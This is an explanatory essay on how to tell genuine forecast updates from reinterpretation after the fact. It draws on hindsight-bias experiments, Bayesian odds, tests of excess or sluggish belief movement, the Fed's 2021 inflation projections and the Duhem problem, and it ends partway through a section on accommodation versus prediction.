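# When extreme forecasts become central: telling genuine updates from reinterpretation after the fact

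## What can change when a forecast changes

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, with a probability or a range attached. Governments, companies and research groups rely on forecasts of energy use, the climate and, more recently, artificial intelligence, and many forecasters publish new editions at regular intervals. The numbers change between editions, sometimes so much that an outcome most forecasters thought remote becomes the one they expect, or the outcome they all expected no longer seems plausible. People then usually argue about why the forecast changed. The forecasters may have learned something about the world or fixed a fault in their method. They may also have begun to answer a different question, or to describe their old forecast more favorably.

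In a hypothetical case, an institute asks five specialists in 2018 when electric cars will first make up half of a country's new-car sales, and it publishes the middle answer, 2045. In 2023 it publishes a new figure, 2034. Supporters of the institute say "they learned", while critics say "they moved the goalposts". Both explanations fit the published numbers equally well, so to choose between them a reader has to find out why the forecast moved by eleven years.

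### The terms

A scenario describes what would happen if stated conditions held, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen. For example, a scenario might be that if petrol doubled in price, electric cars would reach half of sales by 2030. That can be correct even if the price never doubles.

A vintage is one dated edition of a forecast or a model, as published. A revision is any difference between two vintages, whatever its cause or merit. A genuine update is a revision that comes from new evidence or a corrected error and leaves the old forecast on record unchanged. Reinterpretation after the fact means changing the account of what an earlier forecast meant, or of what counts as its success, once the outcome is known. This can happen without a revision. For example, the institute could leave 2045 on its website and explain, after the cars had sold, that the figure had only been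 a scenario for cautious planners.

A "central" forecast can mean the mode, the median or the mean, so people need to say which they are using. Suppose one of the five specialists gives a 15% chance to the years 2025–29, 30% to 2030–34, 20% to 2035–39, 10% to 2040–44, and 25% to "later or never". Her mode, the most likely of the five-year spans, is 2030–34. Her median, the point with half the probability on either side, falls in 2035–39, because only 45% lies before 2035. Her forecast has no mean, because "never" has no date. If she quotes her mode one year and her median the next, her forecast seems to move about five years later, although her probabilities are the same. This confusion is easy to make because forecasts of when a technology will arrive often have a long tail of late dates.

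A tail forecast is an outcome to which some reference group gave a low probability, so whether an outcome is in the tail depends on the group. An arrival before 2030 was in the tail for the institute's panel as a whole, but may have been one member's central forecast.

### Six causes of a revision

Any of the following could have moved the institute's number, alone or together.

1. New outcomes: sales figures for 2019 to 2022 come in, and they are higher than the specialists expected.
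2. New inputs: batteries cost less than the price the institute had fed into its model, and it enters the lower one.
3. A corrected model structure: the old equation added the same number of electric cars every year, and the institute replaces it with one in which sales compound as buyers copy their neighbours.
4. A changed measuring instrument: the vehicle registry discovers that it had been missing leased cars, many of them electric, and reissues its whole series.
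5. A changed question or condition: the 2023 edition counts plug-in hybrids as electric, or takes for granted a subsidy that the 2018 edition did not.
6. A changed group of forecasters: two of the five specialists leave the panel.

New outcomes and newly observed inputs are the clearest grounds for a genuine update. A battery price from an invoice counts as evidence, but not one that an analyst chose to make the model match the sales figures. A corrected model structure can also qualify, since the definition includes correcting errors, but it is easier to abuse because anyone who already knows the outcome can find an equation that produces it.

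The institute learned from the reissued registry series that more electric cars were on the road in 2018 than it had believed, and it should revise its forecast. But the market did not speed up between the two vintages, and a reader who takes the eleven years as a sign of acceleration has mistaken a change in measurement for a change in the market. A fair comparison would first convert the 2018 forecast to the new scale.

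A change in the question or the panel can look like an update even when nobody has changed their mind. If the new question includes hybrids and the 2018 question did not, the panel could forecast 2034 and still expect 2045 for fully electric cars. The median can also move when only the panel changes. For example, the five answers in 2018 might have been 2030, 2034, 2045, 2048 and 2050, with a median of 2045. If the two specialists with the latest dates then retire and the other three keep their answers, the median falls eleven years to 2034. The new panel may be better, but the lower median isn't evidence of that.

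Most real revisions mix several of these causes, and analysts then have to divide the change among them, a task known as attribution.

### Three claims that people confuse

After a surprise, forecasters tend to say one of three things, and listeners tend to hear whichever they find most natural.

"I now expect X" is a statement about the present. An old report can't refute it, and a forecaster who says it isn't claiming credit for an old report. The institute can say 2034 today regardless of what it said in 2018.

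A forecaster who says "My old model, properly run, implied X" is making a strong claim about the past and blaming the miss on something other than the model. Checking the claim requires rerunning the old model, unchanged, with the input values that people later observed. Whether the claim holds depends on what "properly" means. If it means only entering the true battery price, the claim may well hold. If it also means letting sales compound, the forecaster has built a new model and is crediting the old one with its results.

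"I never ruled X out" is also a claim about the past, and the old forecast shows whether it is true. But checking it often achieves little, because it is true of nearly every forecaster who avoids zero. A specialist who gave 3% to an arrival before 2035 did not rule it out, and neither did a colleague who gave 40%, though they told their readers very different things. The claim does harm when retelling turns it into "I expected X", or at least "I was warning about X all along", and the person retelling it may believe the new version.

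### Why memory cannot do the checking

Psychologists have spent fifty years studying what goes wrong when someone asks forecasters what they used to think, though asking is the obvious way to find out.

It can be right to raise a probability after the event. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) gives the example of an urn with red and blue balls in unknown proportion. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour, so the chance of blue on the fifth draw is 50%. The fifth ball is blue. The drawer has learned something and should now think blue balls somewhat more common, by an amount determined by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. But if the revised estimate is 57%, the drawer should not claim to have said 57% before the fifth draw.

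Baruch Fischhoff reported the founding experiments on this confusion, now known as hindsight bias, in 1975. In one, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar episode, such as the war that broke out in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible endings as true, so most of them received a false ending. All the students then estimated, from the passage, how probable each ending had been. Fischhoff compared students who had been told a given ending with students who had been told none. In all 24 comparisons across the episodes, those who had been told the ending rated it more probable, by 10.8 percentage points on average and 23.4 at most. Being told an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was larger for outcomes that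 had seemed unlikely.

The outcome the students heard also changed how they weighed the evidence. Those who heard that the British had won gave great weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats, while those who heard that the Gurkhas had won thought the remark hardly mattered.

Fischhoff then asked 80 students who knew an ending to answer as they would have without knowing it. The gap shrank only from 10.8 points to 9.2, which was not a statistically significant change. Another 94 students guessed how others who didn't know the ending had answered. Those who knew an ending overestimated how far the others had foreseen it, by 8.7 points on average. This last result applies to critics as much as to forecasters, because a critic who knows how things turned out will tend to think that the people who missed it should have seen it coming.

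The size of the effect in experiments of this kind is less certain than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021, finding a fairly large effect (0.60 standard deviations) with 890 participants. The other two attempts failed. In one of them, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues repeated the instruction to ignore the ending with 431 Brazilians. They found no significant difference, and only a small effect (0.12) when they pooled all their comparisons.

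Fischhoff and Beyth tested whether people could remember probabilities they had written down themselves, which is closer to what a forecaster does than judging an old war from a paragraph. In February 1972, just before President Nixon's visit to China, they asked students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to give a probability to each of fifteen possible results, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or announcing that the trip had been a success. They did the same for his visit to Moscow that May, partly with students at the University of the Negev. They didn't tell the students that a memory test would follow. Between two weeks and several months after the trips, 116 of the students received the same questions in a different order, with a request to give the same probabilities as before or, if they had forgotten them, the ones they would have given at the time. The students then marked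 which events they believed had happened.

About three-quarters of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had occurred. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. According to the study's fitted lines, students who had given an event a 50% probability typically remembered giving it something over 70% if they believed it had happened, and a little under 40% if they believed it had not. The evidence for events that had not happened is weak. Only 57% of students remembered giving these events lower probabilities than they had, which could be chance, and in one large class the majority remembered giving higher ones.

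Misremembering forecasts hides surprises, which is its worst effect for anyone hoping to learn from a miss. By the students' own account, 10% of the events they had originally given no chance took place, as did 16% of those they had put at 5%. But of the events they remembered putting below 30%, almost none had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of a judge who gave an event a 30% chance, saw it happen and remembers having said 50%. The judge resolves to be better prepared for events at 50%, and is just as surprised the next time an event at 30% happens.

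Later work on people's memory of their own judgements supports this. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, asked the same participants for three judgements in turn and found the bias in both remembered and hypothetical estimates. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (March 2026), 399 people recalled how confident they had been before a task, and their memories had drifted towards how well they actually did (0.36 standard deviations). Training them to judge their own abilities made no significant difference to the drift. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might do some good. Most of these participants were not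 professional forecasters, and a professional may well remember a published headline number better than a student remembers a questionnaire. That advantage need not extend to the reasons behind the number or the odds on everything other than the headline, so one has to check those in the vintage.

### What experts say when a forecast fails

A forecaster with an accurate record on the desk can still argue about what it shows. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who began collecting predictions from specialists in politics and economics in the 1980s, went back to those whose predictions had failed and asked them to account for it. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he sorted their replies into seven defences:

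- The condition was not met: the prediction held only if a certain policy or leader stayed in place.
- An outside shock intervened that nobody could have foreseen.
- It was almost right, and the predicted outcome very nearly happened.
- It was just off on timing, and the outcome is still on its way.
- Politics is too unruly for a failed prediction to mean much.
- It was the right mistake, because erring in the other direction would have been more dangerous.
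- Unlikely things sometimes happen, and this was one of them.

Several of these are reinterpretations in the sense defined above. An expert who brings up an unmet condition only afterwards has turned a forecast into a scenario. Claiming to have been "off on timing" removes the date from the question. Claiming to have made "the right mistake" changes the standard of success from accuracy to prudence.

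Any of these defences can be true. In Quebec's 1995 referendum, the side that wanted to leave Canada lost by little more than one percentage point, so an analyst who had forecast a vote to leave was almost right. If the institute's 2018 edition had stated that 2045 depended on a subsidy, and the government had scrapped the subsidy in 2020, the institute would be entitled to point that out. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of many unrelated events should expect about one in ten of them to happen, so a single one happening doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Rejecting every such defence would be as lazy as accepting them all, and would punish forecasters who had stated their conditions carefully.

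Tetlock also noticed that experts used these defences more readily when their predictions had failed than when they had come true, although a prediction can just as easily come true by a narrow margin or entirely because of an outside shock. How reasonable a defence seems is therefore a poor guide to whether it is valid. It is better to ask whether the condition, date range or probability was in the vintage before anyone knew the outcome, and whether the forecaster would have accepted the same argument from a rival.

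## What rational revision looks like in numbers

A forecaster can move an outcome from the tail to the centre by correct reasoning alone. Bayes' rule gives the amount of evidence this takes. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

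odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a specialist at the electric-car institute gives a 5% chance to the claim that electric cars will make up half of sales before 2030. She then waits to see whether a battery maker meets its price target, electric cars pass a quarter of sales in a neighbouring country, and a large carmaker stops developing petrol engines. She thinks each of these has a 60% chance if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. All three happen, each with a likelihood ratio of 3.

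| | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| After one result | 3 to 19 | 13.6% |
| After two | 9 to 19 | 32.1% |
| After three | 27 to 19 | 58.7% |

The outcome in the tail of her forecast became the more likely one, even though none of the results was sensational and she kept the same question and method throughout.

She may multiply the ratios only if the results are independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether the claim was true could not use one result to help predict the others. If a fall in the price of lithium caused all three, she has counted one piece of news three times, and her answer should be much closer to 13.6%.

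A reader can also work backwards from two forecasts to how strong the evidence between them should have been. A forecaster who published 5% in one edition (odds of 1 to 19) and 58.7% in the next (odds of 27 to 19) has multiplied the odds by 27. They should be able to point to evidence that, taken together, was 27 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. It helps if the forecaster wrote down the likelihood ratios before the results came in, because hindsight bias distorts how people weigh evidence as well as what they remember.

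### Revisions that one can see coming

Before the first result arrives, the specialist can work out how each outcome would change her estimate. The chance that the battery maker meets its target is 22% (60% of 5%, plus 20% of 95%), and if it does, she will move up to 13.6%. The chance that it misses is 78%, and if it does, she will move down to 2.6%. The average of 13.6% and 2.6%, weighted by those chances, is 5%, which is where she started.

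For any coherent forecaster and any evidence, the expected value of her future probability equals her present one. If she expects her probability next year to average 8%, she should say 8% today, because she already believes that the coming evidence will, on average, support that number.

A rational forecaster can still know which way she will probably move. The specialist is 78% sure that her next revision will be downward, which is consistent because the less likely upward move would be larger. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) with the example of someone about to open the newspaper who is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election. That person has a 99% chance of rising one point, to 100%, and a 1% chance of falling 99 points.

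Carlsmith mainly discusses how people fail to make foreseeable revisions in time. He noticed that people became more worried about a catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) each time a company released a better model. That makes sense if they had not expected the better model, but otherwise they should have been worried already.

He gives an example with a future system, GPT-6. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart", and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate now should be 42%. But someone going by a vague feeling about a distant system may say 10%, or may guess that even a frighteningly capable GPT-6 would only raise the risk to 20%, which gives 18% overall. If GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart and they jump to 50%, most of the jump comes from something they already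 thought was probable.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. These figures imply a risk of only about 8% if the systems exist, and he realised he expected to be much more afraid than that when he faced them. If he had thought the risk would be 20% once they existed, his 2021 estimate should have been at least 13%, which is 65% of 20%. He more than doubled the 5% soon after publishing it, although a coherent forecaster would have put the chance of doing so below 50%. He allows that new evidence may have justified the change, but he thinks he may simply have been wrong before, and that it is best to admit it.

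His revision would then correct an error and leave the old figure on record. He also warns against the opposite fault, keeping a new estimate down to make the old one look less foolish. Someone who arrived at 5% by feel never worked out what future evidence to expect, so staying consistent with that figure has little value.

The rule also assumes that forecasters trust their later judgement. Carlsmith's counterexample is a person with a phobia of flying who knows that a crash will seem far more probable once the plane is in the air. That person shouldn't raise their estimate before takeoff. Carlsmith argues for trusting his own later judgement about AI because he will have more data, but he admits that this is a judgement call.

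People can sometimes rightly expect to grow more worried, but only by a limited amount. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. The passengers will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. A passenger whose estimate jumps to 50% at that point must have learned something about the size of the waterfall or started with the wrong figure.

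### How often a tail can become central

Calibration limits how often remote outcomes can become expected ones. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a large number of claims a 5% probability and is calibrated, so that claims given a 5% probability come true 5% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Let *f* be the share of these claims whose probability ever reaches 58.7% or more. Because the forecaster is calibrated when each claim first reaches that level, at least 58.7% of the claims that do so must come true. But only 5% of all the claims come true, so *f* × 58.7% can be at most 5%, which limits *f* to 5/58.7, or about 8.5%.

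Carlsmith gives the general rule that nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-*x* chance that a probability will grow *x*-fold. A 5% probability should rise above 50% in at most one case in ten, and a 1% probability in at most one case in fifty. The true share is often much lower than these ceilings. The specialist had only a 1.8% chance of seeing all three of her results and ending at 58.7%. A forecaster reaches the 8.5% ceiling only if the probability of every claim either rises to exactly 58.7% or drops to zero.

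The limit also applies to dates. The median arrival date of a technology comes before 2030 only when the probability of arrival before 2030 is above 50%. If an institute published forty unrelated forecasts with 5% in the early tail, no more than about four of the early dates should ever become its median. If twelve do, the 5% figures were probably too low, meaning the institute was overconfident in its main forecasts. It could instead be overreacting now, which it can check by waiting to see how many of the twelve come true.

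Likely outcomes can become implausible much more easily than remote outcomes can become central. An outcome at 60% can drop to 5% or below in as many as 42% of cases without any error by the forecaster, because its opposite rises from 40% to at least 95%. Such a drop is therefore weaker evidence of a bad forecast than a remote outcome becoming central.

Using the ceiling properly requires the full list of tail outcomes, including the many that stayed remote and nobody wrote about. People who collect striking reversals have usually left these out. The cases must also be reasonably independent. If cheap batteries raise twelve different forecasts at once, that is closer to one surprise than to twelve.

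### When beliefs move too much

Most forecasts never go from 5% to over 50%, so a test that uses only such jumps ignores most of the record. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives a test that uses every revision. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1−*p*), where *p* is the probability. Uncertainty is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever the kind of evidence.

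Their simplest example uses two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. Half of all runs start with heads, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the uncertainty that the tosses remove.

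The proof takes two lines. If a forecaster goes from *p* to *q*, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

A coherent forecaster expects *q* to equal *p* on average, so the right-hand side averages zero.

The right-hand side is positive whenever a probability moves towards 50% and negative whenever it moves away. Too much movement therefore means that the forecaster keeps taking positions that are too extreme and then moving back towards the middle. A tail forecast that becomes central gives a clearly positive value, since the specialist's uncertainty rose from about 0.05 to 0.24 as she moved from 5% to 58.7%. One such case is harmless, but over many forecasts other cases have to balance it. The test cannot detect mistakes made from exactly 50%, where the expression is always zero.

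Augenblick and Rabin analyzed 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 volunteers gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in their uncertainty justified. Random reporting errors could produce the same pattern, but only if they were very large, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for a probability near 50%. The same people also tended to show excess movement over time. Among those who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

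The website Fangraphs used an algorithm to estimate teams' chances during baseball games, and its estimates moved about 7% too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, which Augenblick and Rabin describe as close to equality. The volunteers' result may not apply to professional forecasters, since the organisers paid the volunteers for taking part and not for accuracy.

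### When revisions come too slowly

Many official forecasts give a quantity without any probabilities. In the 1980s, William Nordhaus found a way to test these by tracking repeated forecasts of a fixed event, such as inflation in a given calendar year, as the date approaches. If each forecast takes account of everything the forecaster knows, only news can change it. Past revisions are not news, so they should not help predict the next one, and successive revisions should be uncorrelated.

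In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) ran 51 tests of this kind on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. The correlation was positive in 50 of them, so an upward revision tended to be followed by another. A reader could improve on such forecasts by moving them a little further in the direction of the latest revision.

An earlier study by Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) suggests a possible reason. They examined about 1,200 adjustments that major forecasters made between 1978 and 1982, and found that the forecasters responded slowly to shocks, in a pattern consistent with a dislike of large, sudden changes. A forecaster who moves from 2% to 5% in one step seems to admit a blunder, and can avoid the embarrassment by taking three smaller steps. But the first two published forecasts then lag behind what the forecaster has reason to believe.

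The strength of the news may explain why Nordhaus's forecasters revised too slowly and the volunteers revised too much. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Volunteers who follow a political story from day to day get mostly weak evidence, whereas an economic shock can be strong evidence. If this explanation is right, the same person could overreact to small news and still be late to recognise a large change.

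### The Federal Reserve and inflation in 2021

The US Federal Reserve's inflation projections for 2021 show the pattern in practice. Four times a year, the Fed publishes projections from the officials who attend its policy meetings. It measures inflation as the change in consumer prices from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next. The median projection for 2021 was 2.4% in March and 3.4% in June, as The Hill reported in *Fed officials see GDP, inflation rising higher in 2021* (2021). It rose to 4.2% in September and 5.3% in December, according to the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2021). December's increase was the fourth of the year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fed raises inflation projections for fourth time this year* (2021), so the March projection was also an increase.

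The last step was especially large. The highest individual projection was 4.4% in September, and the lowest was 5.3% in December, so all 18 officials had moved above every earlier projection.

These four increases in a row are consistent with the slow revision that Nordhaus described, but they are weak evidence of it. If each revision were as likely to go up as down, four increases would occur by chance in one year in sixteen, and four revisions in the same direction in one year in eight. New information may also have arrived before each revision. In June, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell explained that supply bottlenecks had had larger effects than officials anticipated (*Chair Powell's Press Conference*, 2021). A forecaster who is surprised four times in the same direction has had bad luck, unless the earlier surprises made the later ones foreseeable.

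AIER, an American economics think tank, observed after the December 2022 projections that officials had raised their inflation projections every quarter since June 2020. Chance would usually produce a much shorter run, but these quarters are far from independent because they all come from one episode of inflation. The same pattern across several unrelated episodes would be more convincing. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, showed that combining forecasts of different events in this way makes Nordhaus's test more powerful when there are few forecasts of each.

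### What one path can show

A rational forecaster can produce a long run of revisions in the same direction. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. If the chance of a gaffe is 1% a day and 69 days remain, he has an even chance of winning. Each day without a gaffe raises that chance by half a point or more, so if he wins, an observer will have revised upward 69 times in a row. The observer made no mistake, because in the other half of cases a gaffe would have sent the probability to zero. Someone who looked only at the winning campaign would see 69 revisions that seem predictable.

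For this reason, a single path of small movements cannot show that a forecaster updates too slowly. A single path can show too much movement, but only if it is extraordinarily unstable. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07. Exceeding that takes about thirteen swings between 30% and 70%.

We can't tell whether a forecaster has revised an estimate of a quantity too much unless the forecaster also states how uncertain the quantity is. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, can be highly probable for some rational forecaster. For example, an expected inflation rate that bounces between 2% and 5% could be reasonable if the forecaster thinks there is a small chance of hyperinflation. Probabilities don't have this problem because they always lie between 0 and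 1, which fixes what counts as a large movement.

### Medians and other central forecasts

The rule against foreseeable revisions applies to probabilities and means, but not necessarily to modes and medians. Suppose an official thinks there is a 60% chance that inflation will be 2% and a 40% chance that it will be 5%. Her most likely value is 2% and her mean is 3.2%. Next quarter she will find out which is right. On average her mean will not change, but her most likely value will either stay at 2% or rise to 5%, an average increase of 1.2 percentage points. She can foresee this increase but has no reason to change her most likely value now.

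The Federal Reserve asks officials for the outcome they think most likely, given the interest-rate policy each considers appropriate, and publishes the median answer. In September 2021, 13 of the 18 officials said the risks to their inflation projections were on the upside, and none said the downside. By December, 15 said the upside. These officials had some reason to expect their most likely values to rise, and they had disclosed that risk in the same publication. This could account for part of the upward drift, but a skew large enough to explain a rise of a full percentage point every quarter would have been a remarkable omission from the headline number.

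A median date can move later every year even when the yearly chance of the event stays the same. Suppose an event has a constant 7% chance of happening each year. The chance that it has not happened after *n* years is 0.93ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 9.6 years. At the start of 2025, the median date is therefore the middle of 2034. If 2025 passes without the event, the median is again 9.6 years away, in the middle of 2035. If the event still hasn't happened by the start of 2030, the median is the middle of 2039.

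The forecaster has held exactly the same view throughout, but to an outsider seems to keep postponing a failed prediction. The mean date, about 14.3 years away, satisfies the rule. Each year it has a 93% chance of moving one year later and a 7% chance of moving 13.3 years earlier because the event happens, so the expected change is zero. The median date doesn't satisfy the rule, because it moves later by about a third of a year on average.

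When the published median for an event's arrival date moves back by a year every year, as could happen with the AI Futures Project's medians for AI milestones, the change may not reflect any new information. If the median stays at the same date as the years pass, that may reflect real evidence that the event is coming sooner.

The probability of the event by a fixed date is easier to interpret. With a 7% yearly chance, a forecaster at the start of 2025 would put the probability of the event happening before 2035 at 51.6%. If it has still not happened by the start of 2030, that probability falls to 30.4%. The event has gone from more likely than not to less likely than not, even though the forecaster still assumes the same yearly chance.

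## When rebuilding a model after a miss is legitimate

The tests so far use only published probabilities and estimates. But after a miss, forecasters usually change the model as well as the forecast, and the published numbers alone can't show whether the new model corrects a real error or is just a way to excuse the miss.

Suppose the electric-car institute forecast in 2018 that electric cars would make up 5% of sales in 2022, and the true share was 14%. The forecast combined an equation for sales growth, assumptions about subsidies and the path of battery prices, and a count of the electric cars already on the road. At least one of these was wrong, but we can't tell which from the sales figure. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in 1906, and philosophers call it the Duhem problem. John Worrall, a philosopher of science, introduces it with Newton's theory of gravitation,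 which scientists test by comparing the planetary positions it predicts with those they observe. To predict any positions, they must add assumptions about which bodies exist and how heavy they are.

Blaming a failed prediction on a side assumption rather than the theory itself is not a sign of bad faith. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Astronomers blamed the assumption that they knew of all the planets, worked out where another one would have to be, and found Neptune there in 1846. When Mercury strayed, they proposed another missing planet and named it Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. Einstein's new theory of gravitation eventually explained Mercury's path. Gershman (2019), writing on how people reason about failed theories, notes that blaming side assumptions can make a theory resistant to evidence but can also lead to discoveries.

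### How Bayes' rule divides the blame

One answer to the Duhem problem is to calculate how much the miss should lower the probability of each assumption. Suppose that in 2018 the institute was 90% sure of its equation and 60% sure of its battery prices, that the two were independent, and that the forecast could fail only if at least one was wrong. The middle column below gives the probabilities before the miss.

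| Equation | Battery prices | Before the miss | After, if all remaining combinations explain it equally well | After, if a wrong equation alone would rarely explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Right | Wrong | 36% | 78.3% | 89.7% |
| Wrong | Right | 6% | 13.0% | 0.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4% | 8.7% | 10.0% |

The fourth column follows a rule that the philosopher Michael Strevens published in 2001. The rule applies when the miss shows only that the assumptions weren't all true. The institute crosses out the top row and scales up the other three until they add to 100%. Its confidence in the equation falls from 90% to 78.3%, while its confidence in the prices, the less secure assumption, falls much further, from 60% to 13.0%.

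The last column adds a consideration that can matter more than how secure each assumption was. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, drew it from a nineteenth-century puzzle about why the Moon was gradually speeding up in its orbit. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and astronomers celebrated. Then John Couch Adams found a mistake in the calculation, and correcting it left the theory in conflict with the observations. Astronomers treated the conflict as a minor embarrassment. They kept the theory and gave up the assumption that neither tidal friction nor anything else was noticeably changing the Earth's rotation.

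Dorling argued that they were being rational. He started with a probability of 90% for Newton's theory and 60% for the assumption. He estimated that if Newton's theory was false, there was only about a 2% chance that the true theory would have produced the Moon's speeding-up. Since nearly all the rival theories also failed to account for it, the failure gave little reason to prefer them. The probability of Newton's theory fell only to 89.7%, while that of the assumption fell to 0.3%.

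Dorling then swapped the starting figures, giving the theory 60% and the assumption 90%. This time the assumption fell much further, to 6.7%, although it had started as the more secure of the two, while the theory fell only to 56%. Strevens's simpler rule would have reduced the theory to 13% and the assumption to 78% from the same starting figures. A forecaster who says "the model was well established, so the inputs must have been wrong" therefore still has to show that other models would have missed too.

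That is often hard to show outside physics. Dorling contrasts Newton with Marx, who predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. Rival theories predicted that they would rise, so the miss counted heavily against Marx. The institute's position is closer to Marx's than to Newton's, because many other sales equations would have given a figure well above 5%.

Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, objects that this only moves the Duhem problem, since someone must now justify the probabilities. A forecaster who chooses them after the miss can protect almost any model. Dorling had already argued in 1982 that his conclusion held for a wide range of starting figures. Even if astronomers had been 99% sure of the assumption, the theory would have fallen only to 75%, and the assumption to 16.5%. But this calculation still puts only 2% of the rivals'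 weight on theories that explain the miss. If that share is half, and the theory starts at 60% and the assumption at 90%, the theory falls to 21% and the assumption only to 64%. The larger share shifts the blame from the assumption to the theory, and the forecaster probably never wrote that share down.

Mayo's objection is much weaker when someone can check the blamed assumption separately. Rowbottom (2010), in *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses*, argues that side assumptions have their own record of passing or failing tests, and that scientists can use it to decide what to blame. The institute can compare its assumed battery prices with invoices. If the invoices show that prices fell twice as fast as it assumed, it has reason to blame its price assumption without relying on the sales figures or on anyone's opinion of the equation.

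### Repairs that predict and repairs that absorb

In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1968) judged a change to a theory by what it adds. He called the change theoretically progressive if the new version rules out more possible observations than the old one, and empirically progressive if some of the new predictions also come true. Otherwise he called it degenerating. His clearest example is a change that removes a contradiction with the evidence merely by reinterpreting words, so that the theory claims less.

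The institute could respond to its miss in three ways:

- It could replace its equation with one in which buyers copy their neighbours. This explains the 14%, and it also implies that sales should cluster in streets that already have electric cars, which the old equation did not.
- It could add a term for "unusual enthusiasm" that applies only to 2022. This fits the 14% perfectly and predicts nothing else.
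- It could explain that "electric cars" in the 2018 edition had meant cars bought without a subsidy, which did make up about 5% of sales. This is reinterpretation after the fact, unless the 2018 edition contains that definition.

A repair of the first kind still needs testing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes Elie Zahar's classification, which separates repairs with no new consequences from repairs whose new consequences nobody has yet confirmed. The neighbour equation belongs with the unconfirmed repairs until someone looks at the streets. Zahar also objected to repairs that don't fit the ideas behind the research. For example, an institute that explains all its forecasts by prices shouldn't explain a single year by fashion.

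Lakatos argued that scientists should abandon a theory after a miss only when they have a better one, because all theories face counterexamples. He also allowed that the supposed counterexample may be wrong. In the nineteenth century, William Prout's theory implied that the atomic weight of every element was a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's, but Jean Stas measured chlorine at 35.5. The measurement refuted Prout only if the chemists' purification methods had produced a single pure substance. Chemists later learned that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, which those methods could not separate. A forecaster may likewise be right to question the data, provided that doing so leads to a better measurement.

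According to Mayo, Lakatos conceded that scientists can defend any central theory "progressively" if they keep adjusting the assumptions around it. Neptune and Vulcan were equally respectable proposals until astronomers searched for them, and the weakness of Lakatos's standard is that it sets no limit on how long a search may last. Requiring a date helps with forecasts, so before the institute collects new sales figures, it should state which figures it expects from the new equation and by when.

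### Whether evidence used to build a model can support it

The new equation also fits the sales figures for 2019 to 2022, but the institute chose it for that reason. Philosophers call this accommodation, as opposed to prediction, and have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it should count in a theory's favour. William Whewell thought a theory couldn't predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes mainly impress the ignorant.

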